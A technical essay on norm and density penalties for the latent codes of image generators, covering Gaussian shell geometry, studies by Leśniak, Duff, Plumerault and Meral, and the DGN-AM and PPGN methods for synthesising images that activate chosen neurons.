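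A shell penalty, μ(‖z‖ − √d)² with weight μ, grows in both directions. Its minimum is the whole sphere of radius √d, so it corrects the length without choosing a direction. The distribution of r = ‖z‖, known as the chi distribution, leads to almost the same penalty. Its log-density is

(d − 1) log r − r²/2 + constant.

The first term comes from the greater volume at larger radii and the second from the Gaussian density. Setting the derivative (d − 1)/r − r to zero gives a maximum at r = √(d − 1), which for d = 512 is 22.605, close to √d = 22.627. The second derivative at the maximum is −2, so the log-density nearby falls by about the squared distance from it. A shell penalty with μ = 1 therefore nearly matches the chi penalty for codes of roughly ordinary length. The two differ near the origin, where the chi penalty grows without limit while the shell penalty approaches d.

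The table compares them for d = 512, with the chi penalty shifted so that its minimum is zero.

| Penalty | Length 0 | Length 11.3 | Length 22.6 | Length 45.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, ‖z‖²/2 | 0 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Ball, ‖z‖ ≤ √d | allowed | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| Shell, (‖z‖ − √d)² | 512 | 128 | 0 | 512 |
| Chi, r²/2 − (d − 1) log r | infinite | 162 | 0 | 414 |

The typical set can also serve as a hard limit on the code. *Learning a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Over the Latent Space* (Shubham, Venkatesh et al., 2020) uses it this way while making faces from ProgressiveGAN, a 2017 generator, look older or younger. A second network moves the code in small steps and receives a reward whenever the face reaches a new age range and still resembles the original person. If a step takes the code outside the typical set, defined by ½|d − ‖z‖²| ≤ ε, the run ends with a large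 negative reward.

### The all-ones code

All these remedies depend only on the code's length. The vector of 512 ones has a squared length of exactly d = 512, so its shell penalty is zero, it satisfies the ball constraint, its L2 penalty is the same as a typical sample's, and its chi penalty is within 0.001 of the minimum. It also satisfies the typical-set condition for every ε, because d − ‖z‖² is zero.

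A vector of 512 ones has a typical length for a Gaussian sample, about 22.6, but is very unlikely to be one. The sum of 512 independent standard Gaussian entries has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 22.6, so this vector's sum of 512 is 22.6 standard deviations from the mean. A vector with one entry of 22.6 and 511 zeros has the same length, so a penalty on length alone accepts both. To reject either vector, a penalty has to examine the pattern of the entries, as the whiteness tests for diffusion noise do.

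The all-ones code is exactly as probable as any other single code of its length, because the Gaussian has the same density in every direction. If the generator's first layer mixes all the entries with weights that started out random, the all-ones direction has no special role, and the image may well be fine. The code is more likely to decode badly when each entry belongs to a position in the image, because it then has the same value at every position, while the network was trained on noise.

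A search can also find worse directions than all-ones. Suppose the first layer multiplies one direction of the code by 5 and the other 511 by 1. An ordinary code has a component of about 1 along the sensitive direction, so the layer's output has a length of about √(25 + 511) = 23. A code of the same length that points entirely along that direction gives an output of length 5 × 22.6 = 113. The activations are then nearly five times their usual size, as they would be for a code about five times too long, but a length penalty doesn't prevent this because the code's length is ordinary.

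### Is the origin really a bad region?

Geometry gives a reason to expect codes near the origin to decode badly, but the evidence is mixed. The question arose from interpolation, in which people decode points along the straight line between two sampled codes to see one image turn into another. Two independent codes are nearly perpendicular, so their midpoint has a length of about √(d/2). For d = 512 this is 16, more than nine standard deviations below the mean length. According to Leśniak and colleagues, Kilcher and colleagues (2017) found flawed images in this region and proposed training on a distribution with more codes near the origin.

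Leśniak and colleagues tried to reproduce the flaws and mostly failed. They used DCGAN, a convolutional generator from 2015, trained on 64 × 64 pixel images of celebrity faces. Its codes normally had 100 entries, so their usual length was about 10. The generator had no batch normalisation and used ReLU in every layer except the last, which used tanh. They decoded codes along lines through the origin, testing Gaussian codes, codes distributed uniformly in a cube or on a sphere, and a fully connected version of the generator. The images near the origin looked like faces. When the codes had 200 entries, the images were still face-like but very noisy.

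The faces near the origin appeared only late in training, so Leśniak and colleagues suspect that earlier reports of bad images came from stopping training too soon or from weak architectures. A generator without biases would decode the origin to flat grey however long it trained, so this one presumably had biases that learned to encode something like a generic face. Leśniak and colleagues also decoded samples from a Gaussian with a smaller variance than the one used in training. The results were clearly faces, but less varied than usual. Some loss of variety is unavoidable because G is continuous, so all codes close enough to the origin must give nearly the same image.

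Codes far outside the shell gave unrealistic images. Leśniak and colleagues suggest the scaling argument as a possible explanation, in which long codes produce abnormally large values just before the tanh and the colours saturate. They did not test this by changing the architecture.

Another of their experiments shows that a code can be possible under the training distribution and still decode badly. They trained a DCGAN on codes whose entries followed a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces enormous values. The average of two such codes has the same distribution as a single one, which solves the interpolation problem. But the generator kept producing failed images from the longest codes, probably because these codes were too rare for training to correct their images.

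DCGAN decoded codes with unusual patterns of entries much better than codes of unusual length. Leśniak and colleagues trained it on codes in which a random half of the 100 entries were set to zero. Codes with no zeros, multiplied by √½ to match the training codes' length, gave images similar to those from the training codes. In a harder test, the last 50 entries were zero throughout training, and the test codes had zeros in the first 50 instead. These test codes were perpendicular to every training code, but many still gave recognisable faces.

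Gradient descent partly explains the results for the perpendicular codes. The update to a first-layer weight is proportional to the code entry it multiplies, so if that entry is zero throughout training, the weight keeps its random starting value. The test codes therefore reached the second layer through untrained weights, yet the later layers still produced faces. Those layers seem to work with a wide range of inputs, provided the inputs are not too large. Leśniak and colleagues also added tripled perpendicular codes to ordinary ones, and concluded that such directions may give unrealistic images if they raise the activations enough.

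Leśniak and colleagues judged all of these images by eye, on one small architecture and one dataset of centred faces. Faces may be an easy case, because an average of many aligned faces still looks like a face, while an average of many kinds of object probably wouldn't look like any recognisable object. The experiments make it doubtful that the origin is always a bad region, but they provide little evidence about generators trained on varied photographs.

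Duff, Campbell and Ehrhardt (2021), in *Regularising Inverse Problems with Generative Machine Learning Models*, found the same failure at large lengths in other types of generator. They trained a GAN and two kinds of autoencoder, which learn to compress an image into a code and restore it, separately on handwritten digits and on pictures of a circle and a rectangle. Codes far from the high-probability region of a standard Gaussian produced images that were not recognisable as digits or as pictures of the two shapes.

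### Length penalties in use

Bora and colleagues (2017) used the L2 penalty for compressed sensing, the recovery of an image x from measurements y = Ax that are fewer than its pixels. As Duff and colleagues describe the method, it finds the code that minimises

‖AG(z) − y‖² + λ‖z‖²

and returns G(z). This is network inversion with the known matrix A in place of the network Φ. The recovery improved with more measurements only up to a point, then levelled off. Bora and colleagues suspected that the true image was outside the generator's range. If so, no penalty on the code can help, because every code gives the wrong image. Duff and colleagues saw something similar when they reconstructed knee scans. With the image restricted to the generator's range, the results hardly improved as the noise in the measurements fell. Allowing small deviations from that range gave the best results on those scans.

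Duff and colleagues also compared generators under the same L2 penalty, recovering digits from 150 measurements. They scored the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures pixel accuracy in decibels (higher is better). A variational autoencoder, which learns to keep its codes close to a Gaussian, scored 22.3, a plain autoencoder 21.8, and the GAN 16.9. Total variation, used without a generator, scored 21.5. The GAN's results depended heavily on the starting code, so its low score is partly due to a failure of the search.

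None of these experiments compares the L2 penalty with a shell penalty. Duff and colleagues cite an objection by Menon and colleagues that the L2 penalty pulls codes towards the origin, away from the sphere where most of the Gaussian's mass lies. This hardly matters for the digit experiments, whose codes had eight entries. About 1.5% of Gaussian codes in eight dimensions are less than half the average length, so training covers the region around the origin reasonably well. The L2 penalty's success on digits is therefore weak evidence for using it on codes with 512 entries.

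Plumerault and colleagues inverted BigGAN, a GAN trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes that takes a 128-entry code and a class label. When they minimised the reconstruction error alone, the search ended at codes that were very unlikely under the training distribution, and the images looked unrealistic. They then restricted the code to the ball ‖z‖ ≤ √d, which has a radius of about 11.3 for d = 128. They chose the ball over an L2 penalty because it has no weight to tune.

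Their evidence for the ball is an example reconstruction, shown with and without the limit under three measures of error. Without the limit, artefacts appeared under their own measure, which blurs the difference between the target and the reconstruction before squaring it. That measure gives little weight to fine detail, so a search can add false texture while barely raising the error, and the limit on length probably excluded some of the codes that produce such texture. They also scored reconstructions of 1,000 images for perceptual similarity, but they did this to compare the error measures and did not vary the limit.

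Sánchez-Martín, Olmos and Perez-Cruz (2019), in *Improved BiGAN training with marginal likelihood equalization*, applied a shell penalty during training. Their starting point was MDGAN, a GAN that trains together with an encoder E, a network that maps an image x to a code. The training rewards accurate reconstructions G(E(x)). With 256-entry codes and 45,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, the encoder gave a large fraction of the images codes that were much longer than √256 = 16. The generator could reconstruct these images but would almost never produce them from random codes. They added the penalty

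(‖E(x) − 0‖ − √d)²,

averaged over the training images, and called the result P-MDGAN.

The penalty made the lengths of the encoded images match those of Gaussian samples, as intended. Driving the penalty to zero would have given every code the same length, so Sánchez-Martín and colleagues adjusted its weight during training by comparing the variance of the encoder's lengths with that of the Gaussian. The quality of random samples did not clearly improve, and MDGAN and P-MDGAN had the worst FID scores of the models compared. FID improved only when the researchers also trained the generator more often on the images it represented poorly, which more than doubled its coverage of the dataset with a small loss of quality.

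Sánchez-Martín and colleagues had corrected the lengths of P-MDGAN's codes, moving them onto the shell, but the generator still represented the images very unevenly. Estimated probabilities for its reconstructions differed by factors of around 10¹⁰⁰, and plain pictures with large uniform backgrounds were the most probable.

### Code lengths in current image models

Image generators in 2026 often work in two stages. A variational autoencoder first compresses an image into a grid of short vectors, called tokens, and a diffusion or flow model then learns to produce such grids from noise. The decoder that draws the final pixels therefore receives encoded images, whose token lengths need not match those of Gaussian samples. Meral and colleagues measured token lengths for three autoencoders on 2,048 ImageNet pictures, both as the encoder produces the tokens and after the rescaling each system applies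 before training the second stage.

| Autoencoder | Entries per token | √d | Mean length, raw | Mean length, rescaled | Relative spread, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | 32 | 5.66 | 9.43 | 5.33 | 20% |
| VA-VAE | 32 | 5.66 | 19.85 | 5.38 | 16% |
| REPA-E FLUX.1 | 16 | 4.00 | 9.13 | 1.38 | 23% |

The token lengths cluster, but less tightly than the lengths of Gaussian vectors, which have a relative spread of 13% for 32 entries and 18% for 16. Their centre is often far from √d. A shell penalty with radius √d would pull raw VA-VAE tokens to less than a third of their usual length, and would stretch rescaled REPA-E FLUX.1 tokens to nearly three times theirs. Anyone who uses such a penalty on a current decoder needs to measure the radius first, in the same units the search uses.

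The penalty also has to apply to each token separately. FLUX.2 turns a 256 × 256 image into 1,024 tokens, and a penalty on the code's total length would allow 1,023 of them to be empty and the other to be 32 times too long.

Meral and colleagues then tested how much a token's length affects the decoded picture. They took 1,024 images, paired each with another of the same class, and exchanged either the lengths or the directions of tokens at the same positions. Exchanging the lengths barely changed the picture, while exchanging the directions changed it almost as much as replacing the tokens completely. They measured the changes with two networks and got the same result.

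They also set every token to length √d and retrained the decoder on these tokens. For FLUX.2, the FID between the original and reconstructed images was 1.07, compared with 0.49 for a decoder retrained on tokens of the original lengths. For the other two autoencoders, the difference was less than 0.07. So length seems to carry some detail in FLUX.2 and very little in the other two.

Within the normal range, length penalties therefore constrain the part of the code that affects the picture least, its length, but not its direction, which determines most of the content. The exchanged lengths all came from real images, so this experiment does not show what these decoders produce from a token several times longer than usual.

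## Searching the feature codes of an ImageNet generator

A Gaussian code has a known typical length, so a search can target that length. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) searched a space of codes with no prescribed distribution. Their generator takes the activations of a layer of CaffeNet as its code, and they looked for codes that decode to images that strongly activate a chosen unit. Their method, deep generator network activation maximisation (DGN-AM), produced far more natural images than earlier searches over pixels. It included a norm penalty, but there is only weak evidence that the penalty contributed much to the improvement.

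### A generator that inverts CaffeNet

The code comes from fc6, CaffeNet's first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 units. Write E(x) for the fc6 activations of a photograph x. The generator G learns to turn E(x) back into x. DGN-AM used generators from Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, who trained them on ImageNet photographs to minimise

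λ_img‖x̂ − x‖² + λ_feat‖C(x̂) − C(x)‖² − λ_adv log D(x̂), with x̂ = G(E(x)).

C is a fixed network that supplies features for comparison, here CaffeNet up to pool5, its last pooling layer. D is a discriminator trained alongside G to estimate the probability that an image is a real photograph.

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained the generator with parts of this loss removed. Training on pixel error alone gave blurred images, because many photographs have nearly the same fc6 code but differ in the exact position of their details, and the output with the smallest pixel error is their average. Pixel error plus the discriminator gave sharp images of objects that were not in the original photograph. Without the discriminator the images were very noisy, because many unnatural images also match the target features, which is the same problem that occurs in a pixel search. Leaving out the pixel error did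 the least harm, though it caused artefacts at the image borders and made training less stable.

The finished generator is only a rough inverse of the encoder. Dosovitskiy and Brox measured errors relative to the average distance between test photographs, as Mahendran and Vedaldi had. For fc6, the generator's images had a pixel error of 55% and a feature error of 48%. Mahendran and Vedaldi's pixel search had a much lower feature error, 19%, but a pixel error of 80%. A generator trained on pixel error alone had the lowest pixel error, 46%, but a feature error of 79%. Its blurred images were therefore almost as far from the originals in feature space as unrelated photographs are from each other.

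Dosovitskiy and Brox also encoded G's output, decoded the result, and repeated this up to 20 times. The picture hardly changed over several rounds, whereas with the generator trained on pixel error it quickly drifted from the original. G seems to produce images that can be encoded and decoded again with little further loss, although the first round loses a good deal.

### Codes without a known distribution

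G trained only on the fc6 codes of photographs, whereas a standard GAN trains on random codes from a chosen distribution. The distribution of fc6 codes depends on CaffeNet and ImageNet, and there is no formula for it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that G therefore has no natural sampling procedure and doesn't define a density over images.

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, had encountered the same problem with an earlier generator trained on pixel error. They recorded each fc6 entry's values over 4,096 images, then sampled each entry independently from its recorded values, keeping the usual share of zeros. They described independence as a very strong and wrong assumption. The decoded images looked somewhat realistic but had low contrast. Doubling every entry raised the contrast without changing the images' other properties.

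The scaling argument for ReLU generators accounts for this. These generators use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of setting them to zero (0.2 in the 2015 generator and 0.3 in the 2016 one), and it passes on a positive factor c in the same way. The output layer of the 2016 generator is linear, with no tanh to limit pixel values, so apart from the biases

G(cy) = c·G(y).

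Doubling the length of a code then gives the same picture with twice the contrast. If the biases are small, penalizing code length in this generator mostly penalizes contrast.

The content of the picture seems to depend on which entries of the code are non-zero. Dosovitskiy and Brox took real fc6 codes and set all the non-zero entries to a single value, chosen to keep the length the same. The reconstructions hardly got worse. Setting a random half of the entries to zero and restoring the length did more damage. Both altered codes have the same length as the original, so any length penalty is the same for all three.

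### The penalty and the clipping

DGN-AM searches for the code y that maximises

a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖, with λ = 0.005,

where a is the activation of the chosen unit. The formula contains the length of the code, not its square, and the difference matters. The gradient of ‖y‖ always has length 1. With a step size of 1, the penalty would shorten the code by 0.005 per step however long it was, or by one unit over 200 steps.

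A squared penalty shortens the code in proportion to its length. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, a follow-up to DGN-AM, describe the earlier method in this form:

y′ = (1 − λ)y + ε∇log p(c | y),

where y′ is the code after the step, ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the code, and p(c | y) is the classifier's probability for class c given the image G(y). With λ = 0.005, each step multiplies the code by 0.995. Since 0.995²⁰⁰ is about 0.37, a code that received no push from the classifier would lose nearly two thirds of its length in 200 steps, and the picture would lose about the same share of its contrast. In a real search the classifier's gradient adds length back, and the code settles where the two effects balance.

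The follow-up paper equates noise with a standard deviation of 1 to about 10% of the mean fc6 activation, so the mean is roughly 10. Even if that mean covers only the active units, and only a few per cent of the 4,096 units are active, a typical code has a norm above 100. Reducing that norm by 1 over 200 steps would be negligible, but reducing it by two thirds would not. Whether DGN-AM's penalty was a real constraint or had almost no effect therefore depends on which formula describes the software.

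Shrinking a code towards zero is reasonable when the codes come from a Gaussian centred on zero, at least in low dimensions. This reasoning does not apply to fc6, because CaffeNet applies ReLU to these activations, so none of them is negative and their average is positive. Only an image that activates none of the 4,096 units would produce the zero code, and photographs activate many. Centring the penalty on the mean code would not fully solve the problem, because the average of many sparse codes has nearly every entry slightly active, and no single photograph produces that pattern.

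DGN-AM also clips each entry of the code to the range [0, 3σ], where σ is the standard deviation of that entry over the codes of validation photographs. Unlike the length penalty, clipping rules out negative fc6 activations and sets a higher upper limit for entries that vary more.

The clipping treats each entry separately, so it allows any combination of permitted values. The most extreme code it allows has all 4,096 units at their upper limits of 3σᵢ, which gives it a length of 3√(Σσᵢ²). The average squared distance of real codes from their mean is Σσᵢ², so this code is three times as long as the typical distance between a real code and the mean. Every unit in it is active, unlike in a sparse code. A search that starts from an ordinary code may never get near this extreme, but the clipping would not prevent the search from reaching it.

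Nguyen and colleagues call clipping a "primitive prior" and write that it "substantially improves the image quality". They report that a small amount of L2 regularisation worked best. Neither the paper nor its supplement includes images made without the penalty or without the clipping, or scores for such images, so the evidence is the researchers' own visual judgement. They tried random combinations of λ, learning rate and number of steps, and kept the settings that gave the best-looking images. The chosen λ may depend partly on the other two settings, since stopping early also limits how far a code can move.

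Choosing images by eye was hard to avoid, because Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable it was. Similarly, feature error in the pixel searches did not show which reconstructions looked natural.

### What DGN-AM produced

Nguyen and colleagues tried generators for codes from two convolutional layers (conv3 and conv5) and two fully connected layers (fc6 and fc7), and tuned the settings for each. Searching convolutional codes typically produced the same fragments repeated many times, while searching fully connected codes produced whole objects in a coherent scene. The images from fc6 looked best.

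The order is reversed for reconstruction. When the code comes from a real photograph, the Dosovitskiy and Brox generator for conv5 is more accurate than the one for fc6, with a pixel error of 43% compared with 55%. A generator can evidently decode real codes very well and still give poor pictures during a search, because the search assembles codes that no photograph produced. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that each entry of a convolutional code describes a small patch, so the search adjusts the patches without determining how many robins the picture contains. Each fc6 entry depends on the whole image. They also note that convolutional codes have many more entries, which may make good codes harder to find.

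The method worked well on a network with CaffeNet's architecture that classifies 205 kinds of scene, although the generator had been trained only on ImageNet. It did less well on networks with other architectures, producing worse pictures for the 22-layer GoogLeNet and worse still for a 50-layer ResNet, both trained on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues think the cause could be either these networks' difference from the encoder or their greater depth, which may weaken the gradients that guide the search. Another possible reason is that CaffeNet's class scores depend on an image only through its fc6 activations, which the code describes. For another network, the search can exploit features of G's output that the code was not meant to control.

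In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues still listed transfer between architectures as an open problem, and noted that networks of different depths often need different search settings. But the generators were useful beyond CaffeNet. According to the survey, two groups of neuroscientists used DGN-AM and its successor to synthesise images for neurons in living macaques, and some of the images resembled monkeys or showed eyes.

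Nguyen and colleagues ran three further experiments to test whether G makes images look natural regardless of the network it is used with. In each, they trained a copy of CaffeNet on 2,000 classes, half of them ordinary ImageNet classes and half made up of altered versions of the same photographs. They cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled them for the first network, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the photographs for the third. With the same generator, images for the ordinary-class units often showed coherent objects, while images for the altered-class units showed cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail.

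The images found by the search reflect what the target network learned, which makes them useful for studying it, but searching through a generator does not guarantee a natural image. G was trained to imitate unaltered photographs, yet some of its codes decode to shuffled objects in false colours, and a search will find these codes if the target unit responds to the images they produce.

Some of the odd pictures for ordinary classes may have a similar origin. Many dog units gave patches of fur texture instead of a dog. Nguyen and colleagues took five classes with untidy results, moved the photographs that showed the whole object in a standard view into new classes, and retrained the network. The units for the new classes gave tidy pictures, such as a whole school bus with wheels and windows. Standard views had made up only 2% of the school bus photographs and 3% of the tabby cat photographs,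 compared with 49% for the brambling, a bird for which DGN-AM gave good pictures. The percentages don't fully separate good classes from bad ones, since cups, at 18%, gave poor results and joysticks, at 19%, gave good ones. Still, the retraining is fairly strong evidence that the search didn't cause the untidy results in these five classes.

### A learned prior for the code

DGN-AM's searches for a class also often ended at nearly the same image from different starting codes, and that image resembled the few photographs that activate the unit most. Nguyen and colleagues tried to improve variety and quality by replacing the hand-made penalty with a learned model of the codes. They called this family of methods Plug and Play Generative Networks, or PPGN, because the same generator can work with different classifiers.

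Their starting point is a method for drawing samples, not for finding a maximum. Let h be the code and c the desired class. A Langevin sampler moves the code a little in the direction of higher probability and then adds Gaussian noise:

h′ = h + (s²/2)∇log p(h | c) + N(0, s²),

where N(0, s²) is noise with variance s² in each entry. An exact version would reject some of the steps, but PPGN accepts them all. By Bayes' rule, the gradient splits into one part for log p(h) and one for log p(c | h), and Nguyen and colleagues gave each part its own weight:

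h′ = h + ε₁∇log p(h) + ε₂∇log p(c | h) + N(0, ε₃²).

The ε₁ term moves the code towards ordinary codes of any class, the ε₂ term moves it towards codes whose images the classifier assigns to class c, and the noise adds variety. If p(h) is a zero-mean Gaussian, the ε₁ term becomes the decay in DGN-AM. Fooling images correspond to searching over pixels instead of codes, with ε₁ = 0.

The noise also keeps the codes from shrinking too far, which is easiest to see without a classifier. For a standard Gaussian, the Langevin step is h′ = (1 − s²/2)h + N(0, s²). The factor 1 − s²/2 shrinks the code at each step, but the added noise offsets this once each entry has a variance of 1/(1 − s²/4). With s = 0.2 this variance is 1.01, so the codes stay in the Gaussian shell. Without the noise, repeated steps would shrink every code to the origin.

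For fc6 codes there is no formula for log p(h), so Nguyen and colleagues estimated its gradient with a denoising autoencoder. This is a network R that receives a code with added Gaussian noise of variance σ² and learns to output the original. The estimate is

∇log p(h) ≈ (R(h) − h)/σ².

To see why, write u for the noisy code and q(u) for its density, which averages the noise density over all clean codes:

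q(u) = ∫ p(h) N(u; h, σ²) dh.

Differentiating the Gaussian N with respect to u multiplies it by (h − u)/σ². Dividing the result by q(u) turns the integral into an average over the clean codes that could have produced u, so

∇log q(u) = (E[h | u] − u)/σ²,

where E[h | u] is the mean of those clean codes. The denoiser with the smallest squared error outputs exactly this mean, which gives the formula with R(u) in place of E[h | u].

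The formula can be checked on a code with one entry drawn from a standard Gaussian. With σ² = 0.25, noisy codes have a variance of 1.25 and the best denoiser is R(u) = 0.8u. The formula gives −0.2u/0.25 = −0.8u, which is the correct gradient for a Gaussian of variance 1.25, while the gradient for the clean codes would be −u. The denoiser thus describes a slightly blurred version of the distribution, and the blur disappears as σ shrinks. *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* (Alain and Bengio, 2012) showed that the link between denoising and this smoothed density holds for a very large family of estimators. According to *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* (2013), earlier work by Vincent had covered particular forms of autoencoder.

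This penalty is better founded than ‖h‖ because it can represent correlations between entries and patterns of zeros. But R learns only from codes near those of real photographs, so its output for a code far outside that region is an extrapolation. The estimate is therefore least reliable where the search most needs correcting.

### The PPGN variants

Nguyen and colleagues compared several ways of supplying the prior. In the table, ε₁ multiplies R(h) − h directly, so it includes the factor 1/σ².

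| Variant | Prior term | ε₁ | ε₂ | ε₃ | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN-x | Denoiser for pixels, no generator | 1 | 10⁵ | 25.6 | Increasingly blurry images that change very slowly |
| DGN-AM, rerun | None | 0 | 1 | 10⁻¹⁷ | Better images, but little variety |
| PPGN-h | Separate denoiser for fc6 codes | 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | Similar to DGN-AM |
| Joint PPGN-h | Generator and encoder together, trained with noise | 10⁻⁵ | 1 | As in training | Better images and more variety |
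| Noiseless Joint PPGN-h | Generator and encoder together, trained without noise | 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 10⁻¹⁷ | Best images, slightly slower to vary |

PPGN-h is the most direct test of whether a learned density penalty works better than a crude one such as a norm. Its denoiser is a fully connected network that compresses the 4,096 entries of the fc6 code to 500 and expands them again, trained with noise of standard deviation 1. The samples still lacked quality and variety. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the denoiser modelled the fc6 codes poorly, which is plausible, but they didn't measure how well it denoised. The result shows that replacing a norm with a learned density does not necessarily help.

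The joint variants need no separate denoiser. They decode h to an image, encode that image with CaffeNet, and use the result as R(h):

R(h) = E(G(h)).

The prior term then moves h towards the fc6 code of the picture that h currently produces. If that picture looks like a photograph, that code is close to one a photograph would give, with a suitable pattern of zeros. The target depends on the picture, whereas a length penalty pulls every code towards the same point or sphere.

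For Joint PPGN-h, Nguyen and colleagues retrained the generator with noise added to the image, the pool5 features and the fc6 code, and with an extra loss for recovering the fc6 code. They then tried other amounts of noise and combinations of losses. The version they judged best had no noise during training and no fc6 loss, which leaves the same three losses as in DGN-AM. They say that the learned prior is the only difference between this version and DGN-AM, and that it made successive samples vary much faster.

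They acknowledge that E(G(h)) is not formally a denoising autoencoder when it is trained without noise and without a loss on h. A good denoiser should barely change the code of a clean photograph, but Dosovitskiy and Brox's generator, trained with the same three losses, returned fc6 codes that differed from the originals by 48% of the distance between unrelated photographs. If the PPGN generator behaved similarly, the prior term moves even a real photograph's code a long way. The picture may remain recognizable, as it did under repeated encoding and decoding, but R(h) − h then can't be an accurate gradient of the log density.

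The sampling interpretation is also loose. A Langevin sampler would have ε₁ = ε₂ and noise scaled to match. With a denoiser trained at σ = 1, setting ε₁ to 10⁻⁵ and ε₂ to 1 is equivalent to raising the classifier's probability to the power of 100,000 before multiplying it by the prior. The noise, at 10⁻¹⁷, is close to zero, and in practice the best variant is a search with a very weak penalty.

A weak penalty can still matter because the classifier's gradient fades. The gradient of log p(c | h) is the gradient of the score for class c minus the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the scores. As the probability of c approaches 1, the two cancel, and the prior term starts to determine how the code changes. Nguyen and colleagues varied the prior's weight, ε₁, for the "planetarium" class. Without the prior, the image got stuck on one planetarium. With a small weight, the search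 moved from one planetarium to another, and with a large weight, it drifted to generic images that were no longer planetariums.

### Scores and remaining failures

Nguyen and colleagues compared the best PPGN variant with real ImageNet photographs and with AC-GAN, a GAN that takes a class label as an extra input. Inception accuracy is the share of images that an Inception classifier assigns to the intended class. The Inception score rises when the classifier is confident about each image and the predicted classes vary across the set, and its maximum is 1,000 for 1,000 classes. MS-SSIM measures how similar images of the same class are, so lower values mean more variety. The last column counts the classes with more variety, by MS-SSIM, than the least varied ImageNet class.

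| Images | Size in pixels | Inception accuracy | Inception score | MS-SSIM | Sufficiently varied classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 256 × 256 | 76.1% | 210.4 | 0.10 | 999 |
| PPGN | 256 × 256 | 59.6% | 60.6 | 0.23 | 829 |
| PPGN, reduced | 128 × 128 | 54.8% | 47.7 | 0.25 | 770 |
| AC-GAN | 128 × 128 | 10.1% | not reported | not reported | 847 |

PPGN's images were much easier to recognise than AC-GAN's and about as varied, but they scored much worse than photographs on every measure. These were strong results for 2016. By 2026, many generators had better FID scores than real validation photographs.

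The search selects images for their class probability under AlexNet, and accuracy is then measured with a different ImageNet classifier. Using a second network makes the test meaningful, but the accuracy figure still needs some care because fooling images sometimes transfer between networks. Accuracy also does not measure whether people find an image natural. The table has no row for DGN-AM or for PPGN without its prior term, so it measures the whole system rather than the penalty's contribution.

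Nguyen and colleagues also replaced the classifier with a captioning network, LRCN, and searched for images that it would caption with a chosen sentence. Many of the results were reasonable, and changing "red car" to "blue car" changed the picture accordingly. But quality was lower than with class labels, and requests for people or giraffes, which are not ImageNet classes, often failed. Some images were unrecognisable but still received a high score for the caption. These are fooling images, which the search found despite using a learned prior on the code and a generator trained against a discriminator.

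Nguyen and colleagues offer several explanations: the gradients for the 10 to 15 words of a caption may conflict, LRCN may be easy to fool, and the combined network is deep. Whichever is right, the generator and the prior did not keep the search among recognisable pictures when the target network scored others highly.

A natural-looking result can also have the wrong content. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes a DGN-AM search for images that the captioning network LRCN would describe as "A bird is sitting on a branch". The search returned branches without birds. When the researchers edited the bird out of a real photograph, LRCN still reported one. The search had found a flaw in LRCN, and a penalty strong enough to force a bird into the image would have hidden it.

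### Penalty or generator

The supplement to the PPGN paper contains the closest thing to an ablation of DGN-AM's penalty. Nguyen and colleagues reran DGN-AM for comparison with the decay set to zero and noise of 10⁻¹⁷ added, and they report "qualitatively the same result" as with the decay. This suggests that most of the improvement over pixel searches came from the generator. The comparison does not test the effect of clipping, which the DGN-AM paper had credited with the larger effect.

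Elsewhere in the supplement, Nguyen and colleagues say the rerun's images look slightly worse than the published ones. They attribute this to running long searches at a constant learning rate, whereas the original used few steps, a shrinking step size and an L2 decay, all tuned for image quality. The decay may have contributed a little to the better quality of the published images, but nobody separated its effect from those of the other changes.

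Nguyen and colleagues found direct evidence that the generator can compensate for imperfect codes. They added Gaussian noise to the fc6 codes of real photographs and decoded them. Image quality stayed high until the noise had a standard deviation of about 20% of the mean activation, although the generator had never trained on noisy codes. They suggest that the adversarial loss pushes many different codes towards the same realistic images, and that fc6 features describe global content, which small errors don't disturb.

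Random noise is a mild test, though. It spreads over all 4,096 directions, most of which probably have little effect on the picture. If the mean covers all the entries, noise at the 20% level moves a code by no more than about a fifth of its length. A search moves the code in one direction, chosen because it changes the classifier's response, and can keep going for hundreds of steps. The noise test explains why a search can tolerate small errors in the code, but it doesn't show that the generator could correct a code pushed far out of range, the case clipping addresses.

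Montavon and colleagues compared pixel and code searches on a much simpler problem, a three-layer classifier of handwritten digits. One search penalised the squared distance between the image and the average image of the class. Another replaced this penalty with a density model, a Gaussian restricted Boltzmann machine, which adds learned features to a Gaussian over pixels. A third searched the codes of a generator with a two-layer decoder and penalised the squared distance from the average code of the class. The classifier classified every result with full certainty, but only the density model and the generator gave sharp, realistic digits.

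Penalising squared distance from a class mean thus worked poorly on pixels but adequately on codes. This again suggests that the generator explains the difference, though the comparison has only example pictures and no search over codes without a penalty. Digits are also an easy case, since the average code of a single digit class probably decodes to a recognisable digit.

Montavon and colleagues' warning that a probable code need not decode to a probable image comes down to how much the generator stretches the code space. For a code with one entry and an invertible generator, the density of the image is

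p(G(z)) = p(z)/|G′(z)|,

where G′(z) is the rate at which the image changes with the code. Suppose the code is a standard Gaussian and G changes quickly at z = 0, with a slope of 4, but slowly at z = 1.5, with a slope of 0.5. The Gaussian density is 0.40 at zero and 0.13 at 1.5. Dividing by the slopes gives image densities of 0.10 and 0.26, so the less probable code produces the more probable image. With many entries, the factor √det(JᵀJ) replaces the slope, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the pixels with respect to the code.

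An L2 penalty on the code leaves out this factor. It also favours probable codes only if the codes come from a zero-mean Gaussian, as they do in an ordinary GAN but not in fc6. In DGN-AM, a shorter code is not necessarily more probable, and it does not necessarily decode to a more probable image.

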